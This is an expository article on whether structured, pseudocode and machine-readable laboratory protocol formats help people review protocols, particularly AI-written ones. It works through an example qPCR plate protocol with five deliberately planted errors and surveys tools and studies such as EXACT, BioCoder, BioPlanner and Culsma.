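# Structured and machine-readable laboratory protocols as aids to human review

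## What a laboratory protocol contains and what a reviewer looks for

A laboratory protocol gives step-by-step instructions for an experiment, such as what to mix, in what amounts and order, at what temperature and for how long. Scientists write most protocols in ordinary sentences, but some laboratories use stricter formats in which every step is a named operation with separate fields for materials, amounts and conditions. The strictest formats are machine-readable, meaning that software can parse them without interpreting ordinary language. Engineers built these formats mainly so that robots could carry out protocols and laboratories could exchange them. They may also help people check a protocol before anyone runs it. That check matters more now that AI systems write protocols and, in some laboratories, send them to robots.

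### Contents and reviewers

A complete protocol contains more than its steps. *A guideline for reporting experimental protocols in life sciences* (Giraldo, 2018) analysed 530 published and unpublished protocols and drew up a checklist of 17 elements. Some identify the document (title, author, version) or explain its purpose and limitations. Others list the samples, equipment, reagents, recipes for solutions, and consumables such as disposable pipette tips. The procedure consists of numbered steps, ideally with timings, pause points, troubleshooting advice and a warning at each critical step.

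Real protocols often fall short of this. "Room temperature" is a common instruction, but the official definitions that Giraldo collected range from 15 to 25 °C. None of the journal guidelines in the analysis called for a list of consumables, although the scientists Giraldo consulted had seen samples contaminate one another because a protocol didn't specify filtered tips. Giraldo also checked five unpublished laboratory protocols in daily use for warnings and found none, though this is a very small sample.

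Small omissions like these can decide the result. O'Donoghue, Shtedritski and colleagues (2023) point out in *BioPlanner* that slight variations in the instructions can change the outcome considerably, while two correct descriptions of the same technique may run to a single line or to several paragraphs. A reviewer therefore has to work out what would happen if somebody followed the protocol, rather than just compare it with a model answer.

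Before a run, that reviewer is usually either a supervisor or the person who will do the work, or an automation engineer if robots do the pipetting. Giraldo also describes a formal role, the laboratory-validation scientist, who certifies that others can follow the description. Journal reviewers and editors also read methods submitted for publication. *MIQE 2.0* (Bustin, Ruijter and colleagues, 2025), a set of guidelines for the DNA-measuring technique in the example below, includes a checklist for authors, reviewers and editors, with entries for the full temperature program and the controls. Authors answer yes or no to each entry and say where the information is. A "yes" shows only that a temperature program exists, so the reviewer must still judge whether its temperatures suit the experiment.

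Experts don't fully agree on what a good protocol looks like. In *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), three scientists with bench experience ranked the protocols that seven AI systems had written for each of 34 tasks, without knowing which system wrote which. Their agreement was 0.495 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement. The scientists were judging overall quality, so the figure doesn't measure how often a reviewer misses a mistake.

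### Why AI-written protocols need more checking

A colleague's protocol usually draws on some bench experience, but a language model can write equally fluent text without any, so fluency is a poor guide to whether a protocol is sound. Jiang and colleagues also had AI systems turn 294 protocols into code for a laboratory robot. Automated checks then tested the code's syntax, whether its parameters matched the written procedure, and whether it respected physical limits such as pipette capacity. General-purpose models scored between 77 and 86 out of 100 for quality, yet at most 35% of any one model's programs passed the checks. ProtoPilot, which the same researchers built for this purpose, had a pass rate of 96.6%. Passing the checks is little evidence, however, that the experiment itself is sensible.

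OpenAI says an autonomous laboratory can run thousands of reactions in the time a human team might run dozens. In its project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, the language model GPT-5 designed mixtures for making protein outside living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, report 480 plates with 29,527 different mixtures in six months, or roughly 160 a day. People mostly prepared reagents and loaded and unloaded the machines, so nobody was pipetting each well by hand and could have questioned an odd number.

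Two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws that no one noticed until the machines had run them. On one, GPT-5 had changed a required buffer volume, so the reactions exceeded the specified 20 microlitres (µL, millionths of a litre). On the other, a bug in its code converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand. That plate's wells received only glucose and ribose and made no protein. Two in 480 is a low rate, but GPT-5 was choosing mixtures within limits that software enforced, and Ginkgo's staff had written the robot protocols. The count also covers only the flaws that someone noticed, and a plate with no protein is easy to notice.

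Some AI systems include a human check. ProtoPilot can pause at key decisions for the user to confirm that the materials are available and that the instruments can do what the protocol requires. *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) describes a system in which software validates the AI agent's draft and returns any errors to the agent, while the scientist sees the protocol as a graph and can edit it directly.

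### A scale of formats

The choices range from loose to strict. The table shows five forms of one step, spinning a tube of broken-up cells so that the solids collect at the bottom.

| Format | The same step | What the format settles |
|---|---|---|
| Free prose | Spin the lysate in the cold and carry on with the clear liquid. | Nothing beyond what the author chose to mention |
| Numbered steps | 4. Centrifuge the lysate at 12,000 g for 10 min at 4 °C. Keep the liquid. | The order of the steps; the wording remains free |
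| Structured format | Operation: centrifuge. Sample: lysate. Speed: 12,000 g. Time: 10 min. Temperature: 4 °C. Keep: liquid. | A separate field for every parameter |
| Pseudocode | `centrifuge(lysate, speed="12000 g", time="10 min", temp="4 °C", keep="liquid")` | Order and parameters in program-like text that need not run |
| Executable code | Commands for one model of centrifuge, including the tube's position and how fast the rotor speeds up | Everything that a particular machine needs |

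Numbered steps count as free prose here, because numbering them doesn't require a fixed vocabulary or fixed fields. O'Donoghue and colleagues used pseudocode to compare AI-written protocols with a reference. Autoprotocol and LabOP, two formats that both people and machines can follow, fall between pseudocode and code for one device.

In *Building an Open Representation for Biological Protocols*, the paper that introduced LabOP, Bartley, Beal and colleagues (2023) criticize the kinds of format at both ends of the table. Software can't validate protocols in natural language, which are often ambiguous or incomplete. Formats that spell out every machine operation solve that problem, but the detail often obscures what the protocol is for. That could make the protocol harder for a person to review.

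### A small qPCR plate with five errors

The example used to compare the formats is a small quantitative PCR (qPCR) experiment, which measures how much of a particular DNA sequence a sample contains. PCR copies DNA by repeated heating and cooling. Heat separates the two strands. At a lower temperature, short pieces of DNA called primers attach, or anneal, to either end of the target sequence, and an enzyme called a polymerase builds new strands from there. Each cycle can nearly double the amount of target. In qPCR, a fluorescent dye or probe produces a signal as the copies accumulate, and the signal rises earlier when the sample starts with more target.

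The DNA under test is the template. Everything else the reaction needs (polymerase, primers, DNA building blocks, magnesium, buffer, dye) goes into one batch, the master mix, which a technician or robot divides among the wells of a plastic plate. A no-template control is a well that gets water instead of template, so a fluorescent signal there suggests contamination.

This plate has 24 wells, in three rows (A to C) and eight columns. Columns 1 to 6 hold six samples, column 7 a positive control known to contain the target, and column 8 the no-template control. The protocol reads:

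1. Thaw the reagents, the six samples and the positive control on ice.
2. Prepare master mix for 20 reactions at 18 µL each (360 µL in total) and mix gently.
3. Dispense 18 µL of master mix into each of the 24 wells, column by column.
4. Add 2 of template to each well of columns 1 to 7. Take a fresh tip for each column.
5. With the tip from column 7, add 2 µL of water to each well of column 8.
6. Put the plate in the qPCR instrument. Heat to 95 °C for 2 minutes, then run 40 cycles of 95 °C for 5 seconds and 72 °C for 30 seconds, and measure fluorescence in every cycle.

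The protocol looks ordinary but contains five planted errors. Planting errors has a precedent in *LABBench2* (2026), a set of test questions for AI systems in biology. Experts took existing protocols and introduced a mistake that would make the experiment fail, such as a changed incubation temperature.

The template volume in step 4 has no unit. This is a *missing value*, meaning that the step lacks all or part of a parameter needed to carry it out. A technician will probably read "2" as 2 µL, since that brings each well to a round 20 µL. When O'Donoghue and colleagues had a laboratory scientist check AI-written pseudocode line by line, missing units were the most common error, but most of them would not have stopped a competent scientist. Missing technical details and unexplained buffers caused more serious problems. A robot's software, however, must either assume a unit or stop, and the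 nanolitre bug at Ginkgo shows how a unit error can affect a plate.

Steps 2 and 3 are each plausible alone, but together they call for 24 × 18 = 432 µL of master mix from a batch of 360 µL, which leaves it 72 µL, or four wells, short. A contradiction like this between individually plausible steps is a *cross-step inconsistency*. To find it, the reader has to remember a number from one step while reading another, and then multiply.

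The protocol has no step for sealing the plate between steps 5 and 6. Wells this small lose water quickly at 95 °C, and evaporation changes the concentration of everything left in them. The reader has to know what should be there to notice a *missing step*, because there is no faulty line to find.

In step 5, a tip that has just handled the positive control is used for the no-template control and may carry some target DNA into it. According to Bustin and colleagues, a contaminated no-template control can invalidate the whole run. Reusing a tip is often harmless, for instance when filling many empty wells with the same liquid, but this kind of experiment requires a fresh tip before a control well, so the error is classed as a *broken assay rule*.

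On this plate, though, the contamination might never show. If the master mix is dispensed column by column, it runs out after two wells of column 7, so column 8 gets none. Without polymerase and primers, nothing can amplify there, and the control looks clean. Someone who corrected only the master mix volume would then see unexpected contamination in the control.

The remaining error, 72 °C in step 6, is a *well-formed but scientifically wrong value*. The primers on this plate need 60 °C, and Bustin and colleagues give 60 to 65 °C as the usual range when annealing and copying share one temperature, as they do here. At 72 °C the primers would barely attach. The entry looks normal because it has a number and a unit, the instrument can reach that temperature, and many PCR programs use 72 °C for a separate copying step. The positive control would fail along with the samples and reveal the mistake,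 but only after the plate had been used up.

The boundaries between the classes depend partly on what the author wrote down. The 60 °C figure is not in the protocol but in the record of how the primers were designed. If the protocol had included a field for the primers' annealing temperature, the 72 °C would have been a cross-step inconsistency, and a simple comparison could have caught it. Other classifications differ slightly. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses four categories: wrong parameters or reagents, deleted steps, cross-step inconsistencies, and ambiguity. It has no separate category for assay rules.

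Opinions differ on how much a stricter format would help with such a plate. Some think formal steps help the human reader directly, because an empty field or a stray number is easier to see there than in a sentence. Others attribute the benefit to automated checks, since software that can parse the protocol can add up the volumes and track the tips, leaving the reader free to think about the rest. Sceptics reply that formal validity is weak evidence that the experiment is right, since 72 °C is as valid an entry as 60 °C.

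## The case that formal steps expose errors to a human reader

Some people expect formal steps to help the reader directly because gaps are easy to miss in prose. "Spin the lysate in the cold" is a grammatical sentence even though it omits the speed, whereas an empty speed field stands out. A formal language can also require the writer to specify which container a liquid leaves, which one it enters, and which of two steps comes first. The reviewer then has less to reconstruct and more time to check whether the values are right.

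Supporters of formal steps can point to many gaps in published prose. One paper described its test for proteins that bind DNA only "as described previously". To find the steps, the developers of BioCoder, a programming language for protocols, had to follow four references back through almost 15 years of papers. In *The EXACT description of biomedical protocols* (2008), Soldatova, Aubrey and colleagues report trying to repeat a published method for deleting a gene in yeast. The paper gave the strains, primers and PCR conditions in detail, but the method failed. When they contacted the author, they learned that two DNA fragments had to be purified on a gel before PCR could join them, a step the paper had left out. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still describes many published protocols as incomplete or ambiguous.

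### Required fields

As a remedy, Soldatova and colleagues proposed EXACT, an ontology, or vocabulary, that defines each kind of laboratory action and its properties. To "move" something, for instance, a writer has to give the object, its starting location and its destination. To "add" something, the writer has to give a component, a volume, two containers and a piece of equipment. The table shows a line from a standard yeast textbook, an instruction to inoculate a liquid and incubate it "with shaking overnight", next to the EXACT version.

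| Textbook wording | What a newcomer might ask | EXACT entry |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculate | From a colony on a plate or from another liquid culture? | Add a single colony from the plate to the flask, using an inoculating loop |
| With shaking | At 20 revolutions per minute or 400? | Shaking incubator, 200 revolutions per minute |
| Overnight | For 12 hours or 24? | 12 to 24 hours, with the goal of growing yeast until the liquid turns cloudy |

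The textbook is for yeast biologists, who would know most of this. The last row shows that a formal entry doesn't have to be a single number. Its range doesn't narrow the original uncertainty, but the reader now knows what to look for before stopping.

In the same example, the volume field of the "add" step contains "small volume". That is harmless for a colony picked up on a loop, but it shows that a required field only guarantees that the writer enters something, and a vague entry is harder to notice than an empty field.

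EXACT also covers what must be in place before a procedure starts and what exists when it ends. The yeast procedure begins with the growth medium and the plate of colonies in the cold room, so a reader can check whether an earlier procedure left them there. In the qPCR example, the missing sealing step would be much easier to spot if the protocol stated that the plate must be sealed before heating. However, an author who forgets the sealing step may well forget to write this condition too.

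More fields also mean more work for the writer. For the *EXACT2* revision, Soldatova, Nadis and colleagues (2014) went through hundreds of protocols by hand and found fewer than 100 distinct actions. They then asked specialists which details each action requires. Storage requires a temperature and a duration, but filtering doesn't require a temperature because people normally filter at room temperature or that of the previous step.

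One paper proposed software that would read a prose protocol and ask the user for any essential detail it couldn't find. In the paper's example, "Incubate at 30°C overnight", the software picks out the temperature, then asks what to incubate and under what condition. It doesn't ask how long "overnight" is, because the laboratory's list of default settings already gives 16 hours. But the paper warns that the word means 12 hours in some laboratories and 18 in others, a difference large enough to change the result when bacteria can double in under an hour. The user confirms the finished list, but by then the software has already replaced "overnight" with 16 hours.

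*Using semantics for representing experimental protocols* (Giraldo, García and colleagues, 2017) describes SMART Protocols, an ontology based on 175 protocols. Its main additions are the order of steps and the flow of material. Giraldo and colleagues found that protocol writers sometimes make the order of steps hard to find in the narrative. In their format, each procedure has an input, an output and a stated place in the sequence. In an RNA extraction, for example, the first procedure turns tumour tissue into homogenised tissue, which a later procedure takes as its input. A step that uses a material nobody has made would stand out in this format.

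The experts whom Giraldo and colleagues consulted disagreed about how detailed a step should be and which information should be obligatory. This complicates any scheme based on required fields, since someone has to choose them. Ten experts later judged whether the vocabulary could represent the information in 13 protocols, and the researchers checked that a database could answer questions such as which protocols use tumour tissue. Both exercises tested the vocabulary's coverage, and neither required anyone to find a mistake.

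Reporting checklists are looser. Giraldo's checklist leaves the format to the author, and an online version shows how complete the protocol is. A checklist does more than general advice only if someone enforces it. Springer Protocols asks authors to describe a method's limitations, but only two of the five Springer protocols in Giraldo's collection did so. For the qPCR plate, an author who had to list the consumables would probably include a plate seal and might then notice that no step uses it. The "2" without a unit would remain, because the procedure entry calls for a numbered list of steps, which the protocol has.

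### How BioCoder works

BioCoder, released in 2010, goes further than a vocabulary because a protocol written in it is a computer program. Its developers built it as a set of C++ functions, since they thought a new language would put biologists off. They decided that a protocol must not depend on one laboratory's equipment and that its instructions must contain everything needed to carry it out, with no English left for a person to interpret.

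A program starts by declaring the materials and containers. The writer measures a fluid into a container, and later steps act on the container, so the centrifuge function takes a tube rather than a fluid. Other functions cover storage, temperature and timing. The writer can set a time limit on a container as well as on a step, which is useful when a sample mustn't sit for long between two procedures.

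Vague verbs were harder to handle. Biologists have many words for mixing, and BioCoder reduces them to four levels of intensity:

1. tap
2. stir
3. invert
4. vortex, resuspend or dissolve

Every call to the function that combines and mixes materials includes one of these levels. To encode "mix gently" in step 2 of the qPCR protocol, the writer would therefore have to choose one. The developers also warn against too much precision, and say the coded version should allow any variation in temperature or time that the original procedure can tolerate.

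Protocols also contain a lot of advice. "Do not vortex!" is a useful reminder to a person, but a machine that follows the other steps exactly wouldn't vortex anyway. BioCoder stores such remarks as comments, which software can ignore, and uses instructions only for what a flawless machine would need. Deciding which is which takes judgement. The developers made "leave the pellet as dry as possible" a comment because the preceding spin and removal of liquid should already have dried the pellet. If a writer mistakenly puts a necessary action in a comment, a machine will skip it, though a person may still carry it out.

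The reviewer doesn't have to read C++, because running the program produces numbered steps in standardised English and a graph of the operations, with arrows for dependencies and warmer colours for slower steps. The English version omits a container's name when it is obvious from the step before, and it shows the recipe for a mixture as a table. These outputs help because the source is tedious to read, since about 62% of the instructions in the developers' collection only declare materials or mark the start of a new step.

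BioCoder is still far shorter than EXACT, taking 46 lines to EXACT's 704 for the first half of the same yeast protocol. EXACT is longer partly because it describes how to prepare the agar plates, while BioCoder has a single instruction to inoculate. But EXACT leaves out the original protocol's choice between two growth media, which BioCoder keeps. Nobody has measured how well people review either version, but 704 lines is a lot to read for half a protocol. Soldatova and colleagues themselves expected biologists to prefer a summary in which they could expand any step.

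### Errors found in existing protocols

The developers encoded 66 protocols from textbooks, papers, commercial kits, laboratories and an online wiki. The encoded protocols ranged from 12 to 225 instructions. While encoding them, the developers found several faults in protocols already in use.

The most serious ambiguity was in a procedure for extracting DNA from plants. Step 6 said to "repeat the extraction", which could mean going back to step 3 or to step 4. BioCoder's developers informally polled dozens of biologists, and most chose step 4. The protocol's author meant step 3, and the difference could have changed the result. BioCoder has no instruction for repeating an extraction, so whoever writes the program has to decide which steps to run again.

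Two smaller errors turned up during translation. One protocol listed a 1.5 µL tube instead of a 1.5 mL tube, a thousandfold error. Another called a microcentrifuge tube a cuvette, a small vessel for measuring how much light a sample absorbs. An undergraduate class had used both protocols and no one had reported a problem, perhaps because the students could see which tube to use.

In the remaining case, a student misread the instruction "wash with chilled 70% ethanol" in another plant protocol as filling the tube and emptying it straight away. The method required shaking the solid pellet back into suspension, spinning it down again and draining the liquid. In BioCoder those actions would be separate instructions.

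These are real errors, and the first and last could have spoiled an experiment. But they don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many other errors the 66 protocols contained.

The developers also tested whether the translated protocols were faithful to the originals. For seven of them, an outside expert, usually the original author, compared the rendered English with the source. The experts judged all seven complete and accurate, and one said the new version read "crisper and easier" and would help beginners. This is good evidence that the translation preserved the meaning, but weaker evidence about review. The experts were comparing two texts rather than looking for flaws in the experiment, so an error copied faithfully from the original would have passed.

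The most demanding trial used the longest protocol, which takes about a week and involves extracting plant DNA, copying a gene and inserting it into bacteria. A second-year undergraduate who had never worked with plants carried it out with the rendered text as her only written instructions. She could consult a mentor, but her questions were about equipment, why certain reagents were used and what results to expect. The supervising professor judged her result comparable to those of earlier interns, who had used the original description. So the text contained enough detail for one capable student to do the work. But the laboratory had used the protocol successfully for years, so it may have had no serious errors for her to find.

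### Gains from writing and gains from reading

The BioCoder results are often easiest to explain by what happens to the person writing the program. Translators have to notice that "repeat the extraction" leaves a choice, because the program needs a particular list of steps, whereas a reader can miss it, as most of those dozens of biologists apparently did. Soldatova and colleagues open their paper with Bertrand Russell's remark that people don't realise how vague everything is until they try to make it precise. They found something similar when specifying protocols for robots they planned to buy. They had to give every object a location, and so noticed that the equipment had nowhere to put the plate lids. Suppliers' demonstrations tend to use plates without lids, so they might otherwise have discovered the problem only after delivery.

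If the translator had assumed, like most of the biologists, that the extraction restarts at step 4, the program would have been clear but wrong. Someone reading the finished code would not have seen the original phrase that might have made a careful reviewer suspicious. The developers avoided this error by asking the protocol's author.

Translating a protocol into code can also add errors. In a small study of BioCoder, two final-year students of biology and engineering had two and a half hours of training and practice. Each then encoded two procedures for purifying DNA from bacteria. One student typed 20 µL instead of 50 µL, and 2 minutes instead of 5. Both entries look normal in the code. The same student put a centrifuge step in a comment, so a machine would have skipped it. That student took about two hours per protocol, and the other took 70 minutes.

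The students' programs also shared a fault with the developers' own version, in which later steps could act on an empty tube. Neither the students nor the developers noticed it until a program that tracks volumes reported it. This is a single case, but it counts against the idea that formal steps make errors obvious to people.

The study roughly compares two kinds of text. One procedure was BioCoder's own English rendering, and the students chose almost exactly the same instructions for it as the developers had. The other was ordinary prose from another source, and it led to more differences, including the lost centrifuge step. Standardised wording may therefore be easier to interpret consistently. But the comparison involved two students and two different protocols, and text produced by BioCoder is easier to translate back into BioCoder. The study did not test whether reviewers find more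 errors in formal steps than in prose, or time any reviews. Separate experiments have studied readers of structured text.

Which explanation is right matters a great deal for an AI-written protocol. A human translator who meets a gap can stop and ask, but a language model writing directly in a formal language has to fill the same fields and can do so with plausible guesses. The file then looks complete, and the reviewer can't tell which values came from a source. If most of the benefit comes from writing, a supervisor might learn more from a list of the questions that arose during translation than from the code itself. The software proposed for EXACT2 would produce such questions, although its designers didn't test whether the questions help anyone catch mistakes. They suggested that their format could have exposed errors sooner in a stem cell paper that *Nature* had retracted, but they gave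 no evidence.

Biologists have also shown limited enthusiasm for working with code. The EXACT2 paper says that an earlier approach, which encoded protocols in Python, was "not popular with biologists". Maccagnan, Riva and colleagues built a tool for designing structured protocols, described in *Combining ontologies and workflows to design formal protocols for biological laboratories* (2010), but the project had been abandoned by 2014. This evidence is more about writing protocols than reading them, but a supervisor who avoids code is unlikely to check it closely.

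### Culsma and the single shared file

Chen, Sun and colleagues make a stronger claim about readers for a newer language in *Culsma*, a 2026 preprint. They say that a bench scientist can read and verify the same protocol that an automated system checks and runs, with no translation in between. If so, the reviewer would be approving exactly what the machine will do, and translation couldn't introduce a discrepancy. As evidence, their abstract describes a working end-to-end implementation, but it mentions no test in which scientists read protocols or looked for errors, so the claim about bench scientists is best taken as a design aim.

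The language itself gives some idea of how realistic that aim is. Culsma's *Minimal Protocol*, a short example in the documentation, creates two labelled tubes with stated capacities and moves 5 µL from one to the other. In the same notation, adding template to the first well of the qPCR plate would look roughly like this:

`well_A1 << [sample_1:2uL];`

A biologist could learn to read that line in a few minutes, once someone explained that the liquid moves from right to left. A "2" with no unit would also look odd among two dozen lines ending in "uL".

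Longer operations have named fields. Culsma's *Stdlib Portals*, which documents the built-in procedures, shows a PCR step with fields for the sample, the primers, the number of cycles and the annealing temperature. The wrong value on the qPCR plate would appear as `annealing_temp = 72C`. This arguably helps the reader, because the field's name shows that the 72 °C is not a separate copying step. The reviewer still has to know the right temperature for these primers, since the primer field in the documented example holds only a name.

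Short steps like this one also leave out details. The four documented fields have no place for the heating to 95 °C or the length of each stage, so a reviewer would have to check those values elsewhere. Default values can also hide information from a reviewer. Culsma's *Protocols and Bindings* shows a reusable procedure with a preset volume of 10 µL. If a protocol calls that procedure without giving a volume, the default applies, and the line the reviewer reads contains no volume. The software reports a missing value only where no default exists.

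Culsma also produces a plainer report of the final product, its volume and the containers involved. A busy supervisor may prefer to read this. But according to *Artifacts*, Culsma's page on its output files, the report is derived from the run's recorded state and events and doesn't replace the source protocol. A supervisor who has to approve the experiment beforehand would still need to read the code.

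## Pseudocode as a compromise between prose and robot code

Much of the tedious text in BioCoder, such as the declarations of materials and containers, is there for the computer. Pseudocode isn't meant to be run, so it can leave most of that out. The obvious test case is BioPlanner, for which O'Donoghue and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 rewrite 100 published protocols as pseudocode. They wanted to score AI-written protocols automatically, but a scientist also had to check every line.

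### How BioPlanner rewrites a protocol

The protocols came from Protocols.io, a website where scientists share methods, which had more than 9,000 protocols at the time. The researchers discarded any that had fewer than three steps, included tables or images that a text-only model couldn't handle, or were written too poorly for a person to repeat the work. The remaining 100, called BioProt, were therefore probably clearer than most.

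GPT-4 first generates a set of "pseudofunctions" from a protocol, then rewrites the protocol's steps using only those functions. Each pseudofunction has a name and a list of arguments (the slots for parameters) but no code inside. For a protocol that concentrates DNA with ethanol, GPT-4 generated eight, including `add_ethanol`, `spin_tube` and `dry_pellet`.

An automatic loop checks the draft and returns it to GPT-4 with an error message if it isn't valid Python, defines no functions, includes a function with no arguments, or gives a number without a unit. The loop also rejects comments, on the assumption that well-named functions don't need them. GPT-4 then checks its own work for mistakes and omissions, and finally a laboratory scientist compares the result with the original line by line.

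Step 4 of the qPCR protocol might come out like this:

`add_template(wells="columns 1 to 7", volume="2", tip="fresh for each column")`

The loop should reject the bare "2", and GPT-4 would probably change it to "2 µL". That happens to be correct, but the finished version would no longer show that the unit had been missing. The other four errors would pass, because the loop does no arithmetic on the master mix, doesn't check that the plate is sealed, and accepts 72 °C because the number has a unit.

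A person might notice the reused tip more easily, since the next line would contain something like `tip="same as column 7"`. But that depends on GPT-4 having included a tip argument. A function with arguments only for the wells and the volume would satisfy the loop just as well, and it would omit the information about tips.

### What the scientist found

The scientist left 59 of the 100 protocols unchanged, edited one to three lines in 24, and edited more than three in the other 17. Missing units were the most common fault but not the most serious.

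The edits were unevenly spread. The 41 edited protocols averaged 11.8 line edits each, or about 480 in total. The 24 lightly edited ones can account for at most 72 of those, so the other 17 must have averaged at least 24 edits each, even though a typical protocol in the collection had only about 17 lines of pseudocode. GPT-4 seems to have translated most protocols almost perfectly and a minority very badly. A supervisor who spot-checked a few could easily misjudge the rest.

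The audit also missed or let stand several differences between the original ethanol protocol and its pseudocode. The appendix includes this pseudocode, which served as the reference for scoring.

| Original protocol | Pseudocode |
|---|---|
| Add sodium acetate or, in a different proportion, ammonium acetate | Sodium acetate only |
| Add 2 to 3 volumes of ethanol | `volumes_ethanol=2` |
| Freeze overnight "in -20" | `temperature=-20`, still with no unit |
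| Add the desired quantity of water, with a reader's note recommending TE buffer instead | `solvent="TE_buffer"` |

A competent scientist would probably accept all of these choices, and the buffer is arguably an improvement. But the pseudocode doesn't record that anyone made a choice. It also has a step that dries "pellet" and a later one that dissolves "pellet_a". A careful reader might notice the mismatch, but Python can't detect it because both names are just text.

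The ban on comments could make this worse. When O'Donoghue and colleagues later had GPT-4 write a new protocol for use in the laboratory, the line for adding glycerol gave the volume as 0.5 with no unit. Only a comment beside it explained that this meant 0.5 mL of 50% glycerol, so deleting the comments would have removed the unit and concentration a person needed to follow the protocol.

The audit shows that a scientist can check pseudocode against the original protocol line by line, at least for 100 fairly short protocols. It doesn't show that pseudocode is easier to check than prose, because nobody reviewed a prose version for comparison and the paper doesn't report how long the work took. A supervisor who receives a new protocol from an AI system usually has no original to compare it with, and so has to judge the experiment itself.

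### Scoring a protocol against a reference

O'Donoghue and colleagues used pseudocode because prose is hard to score automatically. In their test, a model receives a protocol's title, a short description and a list of permitted functions, and has to write the steps. A program then compares the model's answer with a reference answer.

The program first checks which functions the student used. Precision is the share of the student's function calls that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's calls that the student included. A separate score for the order of the calls uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other. Dividing this distance by the length of the reference gives the score, where 0 is perfect.

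Suppose the reference for the qPCR plate ends with these five functions:

1. dispense master mix
2. add template
3. add water
4. seal plate
5. run qPCR

A student that forgets the seal needs one insertion and scores 1/5, or 0.2. A student that adds the water before the template needs two replacements and scores 2/5, or 0.4. The second score is worse, even though forgetting the seal would let the plate dry out, while adding the water first does no harm and might even protect the control from contamination.

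When the student has picked the right function, the program also compares the arguments. It checks their names for precision and recall, then measures how similar their values are. One measure, BLEU, counts shared runs of words. Another uses SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific text, to turn each value into a list of numbers, then calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is near 1 when the texts are similar. But "60 °C" and "72 °C" are similar texts, and O'Donoghue and colleagues warn that such measures can miss small differences that matter in a protocol.

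The scores are now mainly of historical interest. With the functions listed in random order, GPT-4 chose the correct next step 57% of the time and the older GPT-3.5 36%. An undergraduate in biomedical sciences, with internet access and unlimited time, scored 55% on 32 questions. The human score may be low partly because two functions can mean the same thing and the test accepts only one. In a related task, for example, a model could lose marks for choosing `Mix` instead of `MixSubstance`.

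The researchers also asked GPT-4 to judge whether a reference protocol or a model-written one better fitted the description. It chose the model-written one in roughly 36 to 44% of cases, not far from the 50% expected by chance. Either most of the model-written protocols were good or GPT-4 couldn't tell good from bad, and the test doesn't show which.

### The laboratory run

To test whether the approach could produce usable protocols, the researchers gave GPT-4 a tool for searching BioProt and asked for two new protocols: one for growing *E. coli* overnight and freezing it in glycerol, and one for growing a marine alga, extracting its DNA and running the DNA on a gel. GPT-4 found related protocols and wrote the new ones using only functions from those protocols. A scientist reviewed both and judged them accurate and detailed enough for a competent colleague to follow.

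The laboratory had no alga, so the team ran only the bacterial protocol. They thawed the cells an hour after finishing it and spread them on a plate, where colonies grew within ten hours. A control plate without bacteria stayed clear. So the reviewer was right about this protocol, but the procedure is routine and the team ran it only once. An hour in the freezer is also a weak test of long-term storage. The result can't show whether the reviewer would have caught a serious error, because the protocol apparently didn't contain one.

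### New functions or a shared vocabulary

BioPlanner defines new functions for each protocol, about ten for every 17 lines, so each name appears less than twice on average. The reviewer keeps meeting new names, though most, like `dry_pellet`, are close enough to English to understand without a manual. But the names have no fixed meaning. `mix_solution` could mean gentle tapping in one protocol and vigorous shaking in the next, whereas BioCoder makes the writer choose an intensity.

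*ProtoMed-LLM* (2024) describes a dataset modelled on BioProt in which models must choose from a predefined list of actions but can still make up the arguments. The list would prevent `Mix` and `MixSubstance` from both appearing, but it wouldn't guarantee that adding a liquid always includes an argument for the tip.

*AutoDSL* (Shi, Hou and colleagues, 2024) used software to design a small language for each of five fields, including genetics, ecology and medicine, from a collection of 16,194 protocols. The software works out which control structures, such as loops and branches, each field needs. It also groups the ways protocol authors use each verb, so that "remove", for example, has slots for details such as a reagent, a volume and a temperature.

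These slots help a reviewer because they show when information is missing. One protocol in the study lists adding a buffer and an enzyme and then incubating, without giving amounts. The genetics language turns this into an "add" step with "None" for both the volume and the container. GPT-4, working without such a language, listed the buffer and the enzyme but didn't mention the volume or container. On the qPCR plate, an empty slot would help if the author had forgotten the template volume. It wouldn't reveal the missing seal, because the whole sealing step was left out, along with any slots it would have had.

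Shi and colleagues tested the languages on 186 new protocols, using GPT-3.5 to translate them. In genetics, the system successfully handled 93.7% of the undefined actions and missing or vague parameters they were looking for. This is good evidence that a field-specific language helps software find gaps.

There is much less evidence on readability. GPT-4 rated the languages on 50 questions, some about how easy a language is to understand, and gave them about the same scores as BioCoder. Three human experts had rated a sample beforehand, and their ratings didn't differ significantly from GPT-4's. But these ratings don't measure whether a language helps people find mistakes.

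A reviewer would also have to learn more than one language. Shi and colleagues found that the operations of any two fields overlapped by between 0.05 and 0.16, on a scale where 1 means identical. They argue that a single language for all of experimental science would be too complicated to use, and that simplifying it would leave out things that particular fields need. Their argument may be too pessimistic for everyday bench work. The survey behind EXACT2 found fewer than 100 distinct actions, and Li and colleagues use 26 in LabCompiler. A short list of actions can work if the details go into the slots.

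A supervisor who checks an unfamiliar protocol once would probably find names invented for that protocol easier, because they can be read straight away. Someone who approves qPCR plates every week would probably do better with a fixed vocabulary, because a missing tip or volume would eventually stand out. These are guesses, since neither project timed anyone learning its notation.

### BioProBench and the missing steps

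In *BioProBench*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2025) kept automatic scoring but dropped the pseudocode. They collected 26,933 protocols from six sources, left the steps in ordinary language, and used indentation and numbering to arrange them in a tree of main steps and sub-steps. From these they built more than 550,000 exercises. The project later cut the collection to 22,413 protocols for licensing reasons.

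When a model writes a protocol from scratch, a program compares each of its steps with each reference step and counts a similarity of 0.7 or more as a match. Step recall is the share of reference steps that have a match, and the best of the ten models in the original comparison reached only about 43%. In BioPlanner, GPT-4 had included at least 87% of the reference functions. The studies used different protocols and measures, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but one likely reason for the gap is that BioPlanner gave its models the list of functions. A model given `seal_plate`, for example, has a strong hint that the plate needs sealing.

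A reviewer could use such a list in the same way, asking why a qPCR draft never calls `seal_plate` when the laboratory's standard vocabulary includes it. This only works if the list exists before the protocol does. If GPT-4 creates the functions from a protocol that omits the sealing step, the list will omit it too.

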